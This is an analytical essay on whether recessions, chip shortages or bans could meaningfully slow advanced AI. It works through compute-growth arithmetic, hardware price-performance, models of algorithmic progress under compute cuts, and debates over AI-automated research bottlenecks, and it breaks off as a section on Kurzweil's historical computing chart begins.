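# Whether Compute Growth and Hardware Trends Make Advanced AI Hard to Slow

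## The claim that AI is hard to slow, and how it can be tested

Modern AI systems are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers that a computer adjusts step by step until the network gives useful answers. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, which the companies behind the most capable systems do on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The amount of arithmetic that goes into a leading system has grown several-fold every year since 2020, and the systems have become more capable as it has grown. AI forecasters therefore watch computing power closely, and many simply project its past growth forward.

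Such forecasts could prove wrong if a recession sharply reduced investment, a war cut off the supply of chips, or governments banned the largest projects. Some forecasters reply that these events would make little difference. The best-known version of this argument comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who says that computing kept improving through the Depression and the wars of the twentieth century.

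Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, makes a blunter version of the claim. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, he wrote that slowing AI substantially, let alone stopping it, is "fundamentally untenable". He thinks that the recipe for a powerful system is simple (data plus raw computation), that if one company dropped out, its rivals would get there nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies slowed down together, authoritarian states would carry on. He makes one exception, which is that democracies could hold autocracies back for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make chips. So even on his view, AI develops slowly without computing power, but he doubts that anyone can get everybody to go without it.

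By September, Amodei (2026) was asking for a slowdown himself, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must reduce the pace at which they improve their models. He could want a slowdown and still doubt that one will happen, but the essay also indicates how long a delay would matter. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he hopes for "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and thinks that this could greatly reduce the danger. If a year or two is worth having, then the claim that AI is "hard to slow" needs to specify how much delay it rules out. A shock that delays progress by four months is consistent with the claim, but one that delays it by five years refutes it.

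In its strongest form, the claim is that no plausible recession, crash or restriction would delay advanced AI by more than a small fraction of the time it would otherwise take. Its defenders argue that hardware improves whatever the economy does, that more specialised chips can take over if the main kind stalls, and that money already committed and rivalry between companies and states keep investment going through bad years.

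### Compute, FLOP and chips

Compute is the computing power used to develop or run AI. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model.

An ordinary computer's general-purpose processor, the CPU, handles many kinds of instructions but relatively few at once. Engineers designed the graphics processor, or GPU, to draw images, which takes thousands of small multiplications that can run at the same time. Neural network training can be split up in the same way, which is why GPUs became the standard chip for AI. A footnote in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a sense of scale. An H100, a GPU from the American company Nvidia, performs about 10^15 operations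 (FLOP) a second. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of that speed perform roughly 10^24 FLOP. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, several hundred times as much.

A company divides its compute between final training runs, experiments, and serving customers. The first two make up its R&D compute. Final training runs account for only a minority of R&D compute spending, according to a March 2026 headline in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A company that runs short of compute can therefore keep the final training run for its flagship model going for a while by running fewer experiments.

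### What makes effective compute grow

Forecasters break the growth down with a simple identity:

effective compute = spending × hardware price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Spending is in dollars and price-performance is in FLOP per dollar, so multiplying the first two terms gives a number of operations. The third term corrects for better methods. If researchers find a way to reach the same result with a third of the operations, each FLOP counts as three. In a 2023 forecasting model from Epoch AI, the uncorrected number is called "physical FLOP" and the corrected one "effective FLOP", and transformative AI arrives in the year effective FLOP pass an estimated requirement. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the same three factors in an earlier forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Because the factors multiply, their growth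 rates multiply too.

Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard with figures as of 5 November 2026. The cost of training grows 3.5x a year, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2x a year, close to the 5x growth in compute, though the match is partly luck because the figures cover different periods. On a logarithmic scale, where growth rates add up, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute and better hardware for about one quarter.

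Anthropic's compute spending is rising 4x a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI's grew more slowly, from roughly $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, or about 2.2x. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains are rougher; *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts them at about 3.5x a year.

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023. If training runs keep growing 5x a year, they must take a larger share of that supply every year, which can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI, in its piece on lead times, expected labs to be able to keep this up for one or two more years. Growth in training compute therefore looks likely to slow somewhat even without a shock, and anyone who blames a later slowdown on a shock will have to allow for that.

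### Hardware that improves regardless

The long-term record supports the first argument. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance, or some 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is again an improvement of about 1.5x a year.

Performance per dollar has grown less steadily in recent years. It rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's new Blackwell generation took over. The figure is an average over the chips customers bought, so a better chip raises it only when customers buy that chip. If orders stopped for a year, the world's stock of AI hardware would barely improve. A slump might also raise performance per dollar, because Nvidia sells at a high margin and could cut prices to attract customers. The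 Epoch series would mostly not show these cuts, because it gives nearly every chip one fixed price.

Even if hardware kept improving by 1.49x a year under any circumstances, a tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years with flat budgets and unchanged run lengths. At the present growth rate of 5x a year, it takes about 17 months. The argument therefore supports continued hardware progress, which alone would increase training compute at about a quarter of the pace forecasters are extrapolating.

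### Special-purpose chips as a second route

Chip designers can trade flexibility for efficiency. CPUs can run anything, GPUs are more specialized, and some chips are built for a single application. *Transformative AI and Compute* borrows a distinction between a fast lane and a slow lane from the economists Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth. Applications with enough demand to fund their own chips move into the fast lane, while the rest stay in the slow lane on general-purpose processors. Bitcoin mining moved to the fast lane years ago, and miners can no longer make a profit without dedicated hardware.

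AI has gone part of the way. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought about 5.9 times the performance of a dollar spent on Nvidia's H100. The figure was about 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300. Epoch AI warns that this comparison favors Google and Amazon, because it uses what they pay their manufacturers but what customers pay Nvidia. The chip company Broadcom doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

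Epoch AI's 2023 model caps the further gain from specialisation at 250x, a judgement based partly on the first TPU having been 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs of its day. Even the full 250x would equal less than three and a half years of growth at the current rate of 5x a year. Specialisation is also harder for AI than for Bitcoin mining, which repeats one fixed function. AI researchers keep changing what they compute, so a chip built around this year's method may suit next year's badly.

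Switching to a different chip design would not help if a shock hit the factories, because Google and Amazon, like Nvidia, rely on outside manufacturers to make their chips. More radical alternatives, such as optical or quantum computers, might eventually replace the integrated circuit, as it replaced separate transistors and they replaced vacuum tubes. But to help in a shock, they would have to be nearly ready when it came.

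### Committed money and competition

A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so those opening in late 2026 reflect decisions from around 2024. Benjamin Todd, who writes on AI forecasting, argued in an exchange under one of his posts that much of the growth in compute is therefore already "baked in" by past investment. A cut in investment today might not take effect for a couple of years, he said, and by then further advances might have brought investors back. His correspondent, who had expected lower investment and weaker progress to reinforce each other, was persuaded by this argument.

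Todd also pointed out that share prices can crash while investment holds up, because the biggest cloud companies' revenues don't vary much with the business cycle. But he added that this had looked more plausible when he first wrote the post. Since then, the companies have borrowed a larger share of what they spend, and capital expenditure (capex, or spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips) has grown relative to revenue.

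If the AI boom collapses, developers' conviction may matter as much as their money. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* notes that Meta's share structure gives Mark Zuckerberg formal control over the company's decisions. OpenAI and Google's lab DeepMind were not founded to make chatbots, as *What happens if we have another AI winter* points out, so a collapse in the chatbot business need not end their main project. A crash could even help the survivors, since a wealthy buyer could get compute for a fraction of its original price. The post *economic recession and subsequent reduction in speculative research* predicts that a recession would end much current AI spending, but concludes that this probably wouldn't delay artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most intellectual work) by much.

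### The case that a shock would bite

The opposing argument starts from the same arithmetic. Todd's correspondent argued that progress depends on exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which both depend on exponential growth in the money and people entering the field. A funding squeeze would hardly have hurt the iPhone in 2017, because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash that it had no good way of investing. AI companies, by contrast, can turn almost any sum into more compute, so a squeeze would limit how much they could buy.

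Here the third argument looks weakest. Existing commitments keep spending at its present level, but the trend requires next year's training budget to be three and a half times this year's. Growth would collapse if budgets merely stayed flat, even if nobody lost money. Investors also have reasons to hesitate without a crash. Epoch AI argues that they will probably scale up in steps, checking the returns from each before paying for the next, and that each step takes longer than the last because the construction projects get bigger. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between decision and use, enough to delay a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035.

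*Finance and AI Timelines* predicts that a bear market would add pressure for profit, and a company under that pressure can cancel an experiment more easily than it can stop serving paying customers. The AI boom may also leave behind less durable infrastructure than earlier booms did. Britain used its railways for generations after the investors had lost their money, and fibre-optic cable ducts last for decades, but specialist AI data centres may be useful for only three to five years, according to Transformer. It adds that hardly any AGI timelines allow for a fall in investment.

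Much of the disagreement depends on how long the shock lasts. A six-month slump could end while data centres already under construction were still opening. After three or four years, none would be left under construction and the older chips would be due for replacement. Long construction times, which had at first delayed the damage, would then delay the recovery.

### An illustrative example

Suppose spending grows 2.2x in a normal year, price-performance 1.4x and algorithmic efficiency 3x. These are illustrative round numbers, close to some of the estimates above. Effective compute then grows 2.2 × 1.4 × 3 = 9.24x. Now suppose a shock changes spending growth for one year but does not affect the other two factors.

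| Spending that year | Price-performance | Algorithms | Effective compute | Behind trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 2.2x | 1.4x | 3x | 9.24x | – |
| Stays flat (1x) | 1.4x | 3x | 4.2x | about 4 months |
| Halves (0.5x) | 1.4x | 3x | 2.1x | about 8 months |

The last column shows how long normal growth would take to close the gap. If spending stays flat, effective compute ends the year 2.2 times lower than it would have been. At the normal growth rate of 9.24x a year, closing that gap takes log 2.2 / log 9.24 = 0.35 of a year, or a little over four months. If spending halves, the gap is a factor of 4.4 and takes about eight months to close.

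These delays look small in large part because the example assumes that algorithms improve 3x a year however little compute researchers have. That assumption is wrong, because researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. Other things equal, the true delays would be longer.

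The second row of losses is easy to misread because "spending" in the identity means the cost of the compute in use that year, not the cost of new chips. If a stock of chips has been growing 2.5x a year, the past year's purchases make up 60% of it. If purchases then halve, the stock still grows by 30% over the next year, provided the old chips keep running. A fall in capex therefore overstates the immediate loss of compute, though growth still drops from 150% to 30%.

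### Delay or slower growth, one country or all

The example assumes that after the bad year, spending goes back to growing 2.2x a year from its new, lower level. The bad year therefore causes a one-off delay, with every later milestone arriving about four months late. If spending had instead jumped back to its old trend line, the delay would have shrunk towards zero.

A lasting fall in the growth rate, by contrast, delays distant milestones more than near ones. If spending stays flat permanently, effective compute grows 4.2x a year instead of 9.24x. A system that needs a thousand times today's effective compute then arrives after 4.8 years instead of 3.1, a delay of 1.7 years. One that needs a million times today's effective compute arrives about 3.4 years late. A crash could cause a delay of a few months if investors return, or a far longer one if they never again multiply their budgets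 every year.

How many companies or countries a shock affects matters as much as how long it lasts. When one company fails, its rivals can hire its staff and buy its chips, and the frontier of AI falls back no further than the runner-up's level. Something similar may be true of countries. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) raises the possibility that an American bust would speed China's rise. Such a bust would seriously delay AI progress in the United States but perhaps only slightly delay it worldwide. Rivals can't make up for the loss when a shock hits something they all depend on, such as a chip factory or lenders' willingness to lend. AI companies also owe one another money and buy from one another, so trouble at one may spread to others.

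### Four questions for each case

There are a fair number of past interruptions to compare, from the Great Depression to the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026. They differ too much to summarize in a single statistic, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. What was interrupted? A fall in share prices, a fall in capex, a ban on selling chips and a pause in training act on different terms of the identity, and some of them may not touch compute at all.

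2. How far did compute fall below its trend? The comparison has to be with the path that people could have expected. Compute that grows 30% in a year has not fallen, and may still be far behind.

3. What happened to capability? Less compute is a loss of an input, and what systems can do might hold up anyway. Public releases can also mislead. Elon Musk, responding to Amodei's September essay, said that research itself was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. In that event a pause would show up in the products and hardly at all in the laboratory.

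4. What replaced the lost input? Governments may step in for private investors, engineers may get more out of older chips, or a rival may take over the work. If a substitute turned up, it matters whether it would be there next time. A state that paid for computers in wartime is poor evidence about a peacetime crash in which no state steps in.

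## How much a cut in computing power would slow AI: two models

A shock to compute should also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers need compute to run experiments. If it didn't, and algorithms kept improving 3x a year, a year without the usual 5x growth in compute would delay AI by only about seven months. Two models estimate how much algorithms would slow. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker modeled compute growing more slowly than before, and a later model, from 2026, covers a sudden loss that leaves a company with a tenth of its compute. Both depend heavily on how much algorithmic research needs compute, and the evidence on that is poor.

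### When compute grows more slowly

Whitfill and colleagues measure capability by time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate (usually 50%). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, developed the measure using software tasks. It found that the time horizon of leading systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. OpenAI's R&D compute also grew exponentially over roughly those years, at nearly the same rate. Two lines that rise together prove little about cause, so the model adds a small theory of how compute turns into capability. It has two equations:

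Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A × C is effective compute. F is whatever smooth function turns effective compute into time horizon. In the second equation, dA/dt is the speed at which algorithms improve, and E is the compute that goes into experiments. Dividing both sides by A makes it easier to read:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

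More experiments speed up progress, and λ determines by how much. Better algorithms make the next improvement harder to find, and β determines how much harder. Economists have long used this equation for research in general, usually with researchers in place of experiments (E). Using experiments instead is the model's strongest assumption, because it implies that even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers, human or artificial, would not speed up progress without more compute.

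The main result follows in four steps. Growth rates here are logarithmic, so they add where the quantities multiply.

1. Suppose that 1% more effective compute lengthens the time horizon by γ%. Then growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A).

2. When E grows steadily, the top of the fraction E^λ / A^β grows at λ times the growth rate of E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. If the top grows faster, algorithmic progress speeds up, and the bottom then grows faster too, until the two match. At that point, growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that at present growth rates, half of any gap closes within months.

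3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total. Substituting step 2 into step 1 gives growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute.

4. Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in the data, so γ must have been steady as well. If it stays steady, the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute.

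Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, the time horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as R&D compute, which fits the nearly parallel lines. If compute growth halves, the time horizon eventually doubles every fourteen months instead of every seven.

The formula implies that progress stops when compute stops growing, but only in the long run. With E fixed, A^β still rises by the same amount every year, so algorithms keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

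### Testing the model on Llama and Qwen

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models that share their algorithms but differ in training compute, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. If γ is constant, the logarithm of time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families.

Across 30 data points, a single slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained once each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level (a "shared-slope R²" of 0.906). The line flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same body of text, which left the largest model short of data for its size. Replacing actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training loss raised the R² to 0.949.

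This is decent evidence for half of the model. The data cover about four orders of magnitude of compute, but they come from only two families of AI models, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks. All the AI models in a family use the same algorithms, so the test can't show where better algorithms come from. The assumption that experiments drive algorithmic progress remains untested, and most of the predicted delay depends on it.

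A slightly flattening curve, which reflects diminishing returns, fits even better than the straight line (0.972). With this curve, a compute slowdown delays AI's ability to do one-week tasks by seven years, compared with two years under the straight line.

### A delay without a crash

Whitfill and colleagues based their main forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that the number of operations a dollar buys would keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, and that after 2030 compute would keep growing at its 2029–2030 rate. In this forecast, compute grows at roughly its historical rate until about 2028 and then more slowly.

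AI systems that complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability then arrive in 2033 instead of in 2029, as on the old trend. Systems with 80% reliability on these tasks arrive seven years later than on the old trend. The delay is longer for the harder milestone because more of the progress toward it happens after compute growth slows.

In this scenario, OpenAI carries out its plans in full, and no recession or ban occurs. The delay comes from spending growing more slowly than it used to. If the model is even roughly right, advanced AI could arrive years later just because investors declined to multiply their investment every year.

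Recent trends seem to fit the forecast's model poorly. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that time horizons have doubled about every three months since 2024, or grown 16x a year. Because compute and time horizon had grown at nearly the same rate, the model would require R&D compute to have also grown about 16x a year, or about 8x if the doubling time were four months. Spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic, combined with better hardware, suggest growth closer to 3x to 6x.

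Something other than growth in total compute has lengthened time horizons. AI companies have begun training systems by having them attempt math or coding problems and learn from whether their answers are correct, which may have brought a large one-time gain. AI systems have also begun to do much of the research. In either case, the steady relationship from which the model derives a constant γ no longer holds.

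The dates now look too late. Chan and colleagues extrapolate the faster trend to tasks several months long by mid-2028. The proportional rule may still hold in a weaker form. If compute growth accounts for only part of recent progress, halving that growth would slow progress by less than half.

OpenAI has also enlarged its plans since September 2025, which could postpone the slowdown. However, doubling the budget in every future year would make each milestone arrive earlier only by the time compute takes to double, and would leave the growth rate unchanged. If Epoch AI is right that longer lead times will slow the growth of compute, some of the extra money will also take longer to have an effect.

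Whitfill and colleagues also modeled the case where progress depends on researchers as well as experiments. They found that halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than before. But they assumed that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6x a year. AI systems that can do research would count as staff, and their numbers could grow much faster. With the same parameters, a research workforce growing tenfold a year would double the time horizon about once a year even if compute didn't grow. How much a cut in compute would slow AI therefore depends on whether such a workforce could keep making discoveries with a fixed supply of experiments.

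### When compute falls tenfold

A company that suddenly loses 90% of its chips still has the AI it trained on them, so a sudden loss differs from slower growth in compute. The 2026 model was built to simulate a sudden loss. It modifies the AI Futures Model, a simulation that forecasts when AI will automate coding and later surpass the best humans at almost all intellectual work. In the modified version, R&D compute falls tenfold, and experiments, final training runs and automated researchers all lose the same share. In the median simulation, AI progress becomes about 6x slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x.

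"Slower" here means slower than at a company whose compute and staff stay frozen at their present level. Neither company is growing, and they differ only in that one has a tenth of the other's compute. Compute is actually growing several-fold a year, so the same cut would slow progress by more than 6x compared with continued growth.

The AI Futures Model also gives an idea of how much a freeze alone would slow progress. With one set of parameters, AI fully automates coding in 2030 if compute keeps growing. If growth in training and experimental compute stops at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, so three years of progress take twelve. If it stops at the start of 2029, the date moves only to March 2031, and the remaining progress takes about 2.2 years instead of 1.2. A freeze removes only future growth, so its effects take time to build up. These ratios come from separate simulations,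 so it would be unwise to multiply them by the 6x.

### Why the model treats training as a flow

The usual formula multiplies all the compute used for training so far by the current efficiency of algorithms. This works well enough while everything grows smoothly, but after a sudden cut in compute it gives the wrong answer, however one enters the cut into the formula.

Suppose a company has put 100 units of compute into its best model and has been adding 100 a year. After the shock it can add only 10 a year. Modeling this as a fall in the total from 100 to 10 overstates the damage, because it treats the company as if it had lost its model and had to retrain from scratch. Leaving the total at 100 and adding 10 a year understates the damage, because if researchers then double the efficiency of their algorithms, the formula also doubles the value of the 100 old units, even though the company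 used the old algorithms for them.

The 2026 model avoids both errors by valuing each operation at the efficiency of the algorithms in use when the company performed it:

dZ/dt = T × S

Z is the effective compute built up in the best model, T is the number of training operations a year, and S is algorithmic efficiency. A better algorithm increases the effective compute gained from each future training operation, but not from past ones. The rate of AI progress is the growth rate of Z, which is T × S / Z.

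On the day of the cut, T falls to a tenth of its previous value, and the rate of progress falls with it. The rate then partly recovers. S keeps improving while Z grows slowly, so S / Z rises until Z grows as fast as S. After that, AI progresses at the same rate as its algorithms, which improve more slowly than before the cut because researchers can run fewer experiments.

### Calculating the slowdown

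The size of the lasting slowdown follows from these assumptions and a law for algorithms much like the one Whitfill and colleagues use:

growth rate of S ∝ R / S^β

R is research effort, which combines experiments with human and AI labour. If the cut reduces R by a factor of k, the company with less compute progresses N times slower than the other, with each company's speed measured when it reaches the same capability Z.

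The poorer company has less compute, so it needs better algorithms to reach the same capability. Say they are u times as efficient. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, and its algorithms improve more slowly for two reasons, the smaller research effort and the harder search:

N = k × u^β

The rate of progress also equals T × S / Z. The poorer company has a tenth of the T, u times the S and the same Z, so:

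N = 10 / u

Replacing u in the first equation with 10 / N and solving for N gives:

N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

The extreme cases make sense. If ideas never get harder to find (β = 0), the slowdown equals the fall in research effort, k. If they get harder extremely quickly, better algorithms can hardly make up for lost compute, and N approaches the full 10.

Suppose research effort falls by a factor of 4 and β is 0.5. Then N = 4^(2/3) × 10^(1/3) = 2.52 × 2.15, or about 5.4. The poorer company reaches each level of capability with algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient as the richer company's. Progress that would take a year with compute frozen takes about 5.4 years.

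| Fall in research effort | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 2.5x | 4.0x | 5.0x | 6.3x |
| 4x | 4.0x | 5.4x | 6.3x | 7.4x |
| 8x | 8.0x | 8.6x | 8.9x | 9.3x |

Nobody has measured k or β well. The 2026 model takes the effect of experimental compute on algorithmic progress from a poll of AI researchers, and most of the uncertainty in its result comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now. Chan and colleagues provide an outside estimate of β by averaging estimates from three areas of AI research. Their average is 1.01, which with k = 4 gives a slowdown of about 6.3x. Those estimates use other measures of research effort, so the agreement with the median of 6x may be partly luck.

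The model also treats AI development as one training run that never has to start again. Real companies sometimes do start again, perhaps to use a new architecture, and doing so would be hard with a tenth of the compute. That suggests a slowdown larger than 6x. On the other hand, a company short of compute would protect the experiments it valued most instead of cutting everything by the same proportion, which should reduce the slowdown.

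A 6x slowdown also lasts only as long as compute stays down. If compute fell tenfold and then immediately resumed growing 5x a year, it would return to its old level in about 17 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the delay to each later milestone would eventually be about 17 months.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5x to 10x a year, and the effect of a compute freeze depends heavily on which is right. Suppose that compute, which had been growing 5x a year, stops growing, and that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on growing compute. If algorithms improve 10x a year, effective compute keeps 59% of its logarithmic growth rate. If they improve 3x, it keeps 41%, and at 1.5x only 20%. The same freeze could therefore slow progress by a factor of about 1.7 to 5, before counting any slowdown in algorithmic progress caused by the freeze.

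The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect several of them in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that progress was 3x a year for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. In 2026 Ho estimated 10x a year with later stages of training included. The 3.5x estimate from Whitfill and colleagues also includes later stages, but its 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives 4x to 8x, depending on which generation of Llama is the reference and how one defines the frontier, and one of its intervals extends down to 1x, which means no progress.

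Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they measure how much models improve, subtract the improvement expected from extra training compute, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. That remainder also includes gains from better data and any gains that appear only with large amounts of compute.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

An algorithmic improvement might halve the compute needed for small and large models alike, or it might save nothing in a small model and nine tenths in a large one. If most past improvements were of the second kind, part of what looks like algorithmic progress came from growing compute, and that part would fade if compute stopped growing.

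*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that all the improvements it tested in small models together gave an efficiency gain of about 7.9x. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implied 22,000x over about a decade. Accounting for scale raises the 2025 paper's estimated total to about 3,360x, which closes much of the gap. At 2023 compute levels, 72% of the gain, measured logarithmically, came from replacing LSTMs (an older kind of network that reads text one step at a time) with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from training smaller models on more data.

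One invention, the Transformer, accounts for most of the decade's gain, so the average is a weak basis for projecting a steady 3x a year. Nobody knows when the next invention of that importance will come, or how much compute it will take to recognise it.

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reached a similar view by sorting improvements into those that help at any size and those that need scale. Josephson's team tested several on a small language model with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, while the literature suggests the Transformer gives 10x to 50x at large scale. An improvement that reduces the memory large models need gave no training benefit in the small one. Josephson guesses that scale-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of past gains, but this figure is very rough because the tests measured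 only pretraining and the classification relied partly on published work about larger models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides evidence for both sides. It trained its V3 model in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used about 31 million hours on more powerful chips for the largest Llama 3.1 model. Clever methods evidently saved much of the compute. But Josephson points out that the methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at scale, and DeepSeek still had enough chips to use them.

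An extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues shows what scale-dependence would mean in a freeze. Suppose capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of algorithms. When T and A are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough compute to benefit from better algorithms. Raising T to 1,000 as well increases capability to 1,000,000. If AI worked this way, researchers could keep inventing better algorithms through a long slump and see almost no gain in capability until compute recovered.

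Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods that would use it. If they expected compute to stay flat, they would look for other methods. The historical record can't settle this, since compute has grown rapidly throughout the period it covers.

### Whether AI researchers could do without more compute

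If AI systems took over the research itself, almost any cut in compute would still leave plenty of researchers, but compute for experiments would be scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's compute could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems needed about as much compute to run as today's systems. A tenfold cut would still leave the equivalent of at least 200,000 researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

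Optimists about such a workforce expect progress to accelerate even with compute frozen, because each improvement in AI would also improve the researchers working on the next one. This depends on the return to research effort, r. If r is above 1, the workforce grows fast enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, and calculate that if nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But two of the three 90% intervals extend below 1. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so they probably overstate what r would be in a freeze.

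Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure directly whether labour can replace compute. They looked at how four AI companies changed their mix of staff and research compute between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed. They estimated the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means companies can readily replace one input with the other, and a value below 1 means a shortage of either holds back research. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, they got −0.10, which is impossible in their model but not statistically different from zero.

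Those estimates are about as far apart as they could be, and 27 observations are too few to show which is right. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If that ratio changed much, the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. In their second version, a company whose research compute and largest training runs both shrink tenfold can run as many experiments at its new, smaller scale as it ran at the old one. But if gains depend on scale, those smaller experiments might not teach the company what it needs to know.

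The most detailed case against a compute bottleneck is Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics borrow estimates from manufacturing, where labour and machines can replace each other only up to a point. On one such estimate, unlimited AI labour with fixed compute could make algorithmic progress at most 6x faster. Forethought considers this implausibly low because AI researchers, unlike manufacturers, can often extrapolate from small experiments. They can also stop unpromising experiments early, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. The largest training runs have also grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so that supply can support fewer near-frontier experiments than before, yet algorithmic progress hasn't visibly slowed.

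Josephson has a fair reply to that last point. An experiment that a leading company calls small may now use hundreds of H100s, which would have been a vast amount of compute a few years ago. Experiments that shrank relative to the frontier still grew in absolute terms, and may have been just large enough to reveal which methods work at scale. With a tenfold cut in compute, companies could no longer run many of them.

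Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI already helps research enough for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. If algorithms and research effort both grow about 3x a year, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15% for progress to accelerate in this way. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a gain of 16 points, or about 9% a point. Self-reports like these probably exaggerate, so today's systems seem to fall well short of 15%, though the benefit per point is rising.

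That conclusion is uncertain because it depends on the assumed growth rates. With Ho's figure of 10x a year for algorithmic progress and research effort still growing 3x, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which the reported gain already exceeds. Research effort may well be growing faster than 3x now, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

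Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI research could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. But even if AI research could accelerate on fixed compute, losing compute could still slow it. In the formula Forethought uses, whenever compute is a bottleneck, the maximum speed of progress is proportional to the amount of compute. With the tightest bottleneck that Forethought finds likely for AI, unlimited AI researchers could make progress about 32x faster than today. A tenfold cut in compute would lower that maximum to about 3x. With a bottleneck half as tight, the maximum is about 1,000x, and a tenfold cut would lower it to about 100x.

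## Computing through the Depression, wars and recessions

Kurzweil's case rests largely on one chart. It shows how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy at various dates since about 1900, on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points run from mechanical calculators through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. They rise along a line that curves slightly upwards, with no obvious dip during the Depression or either world war.

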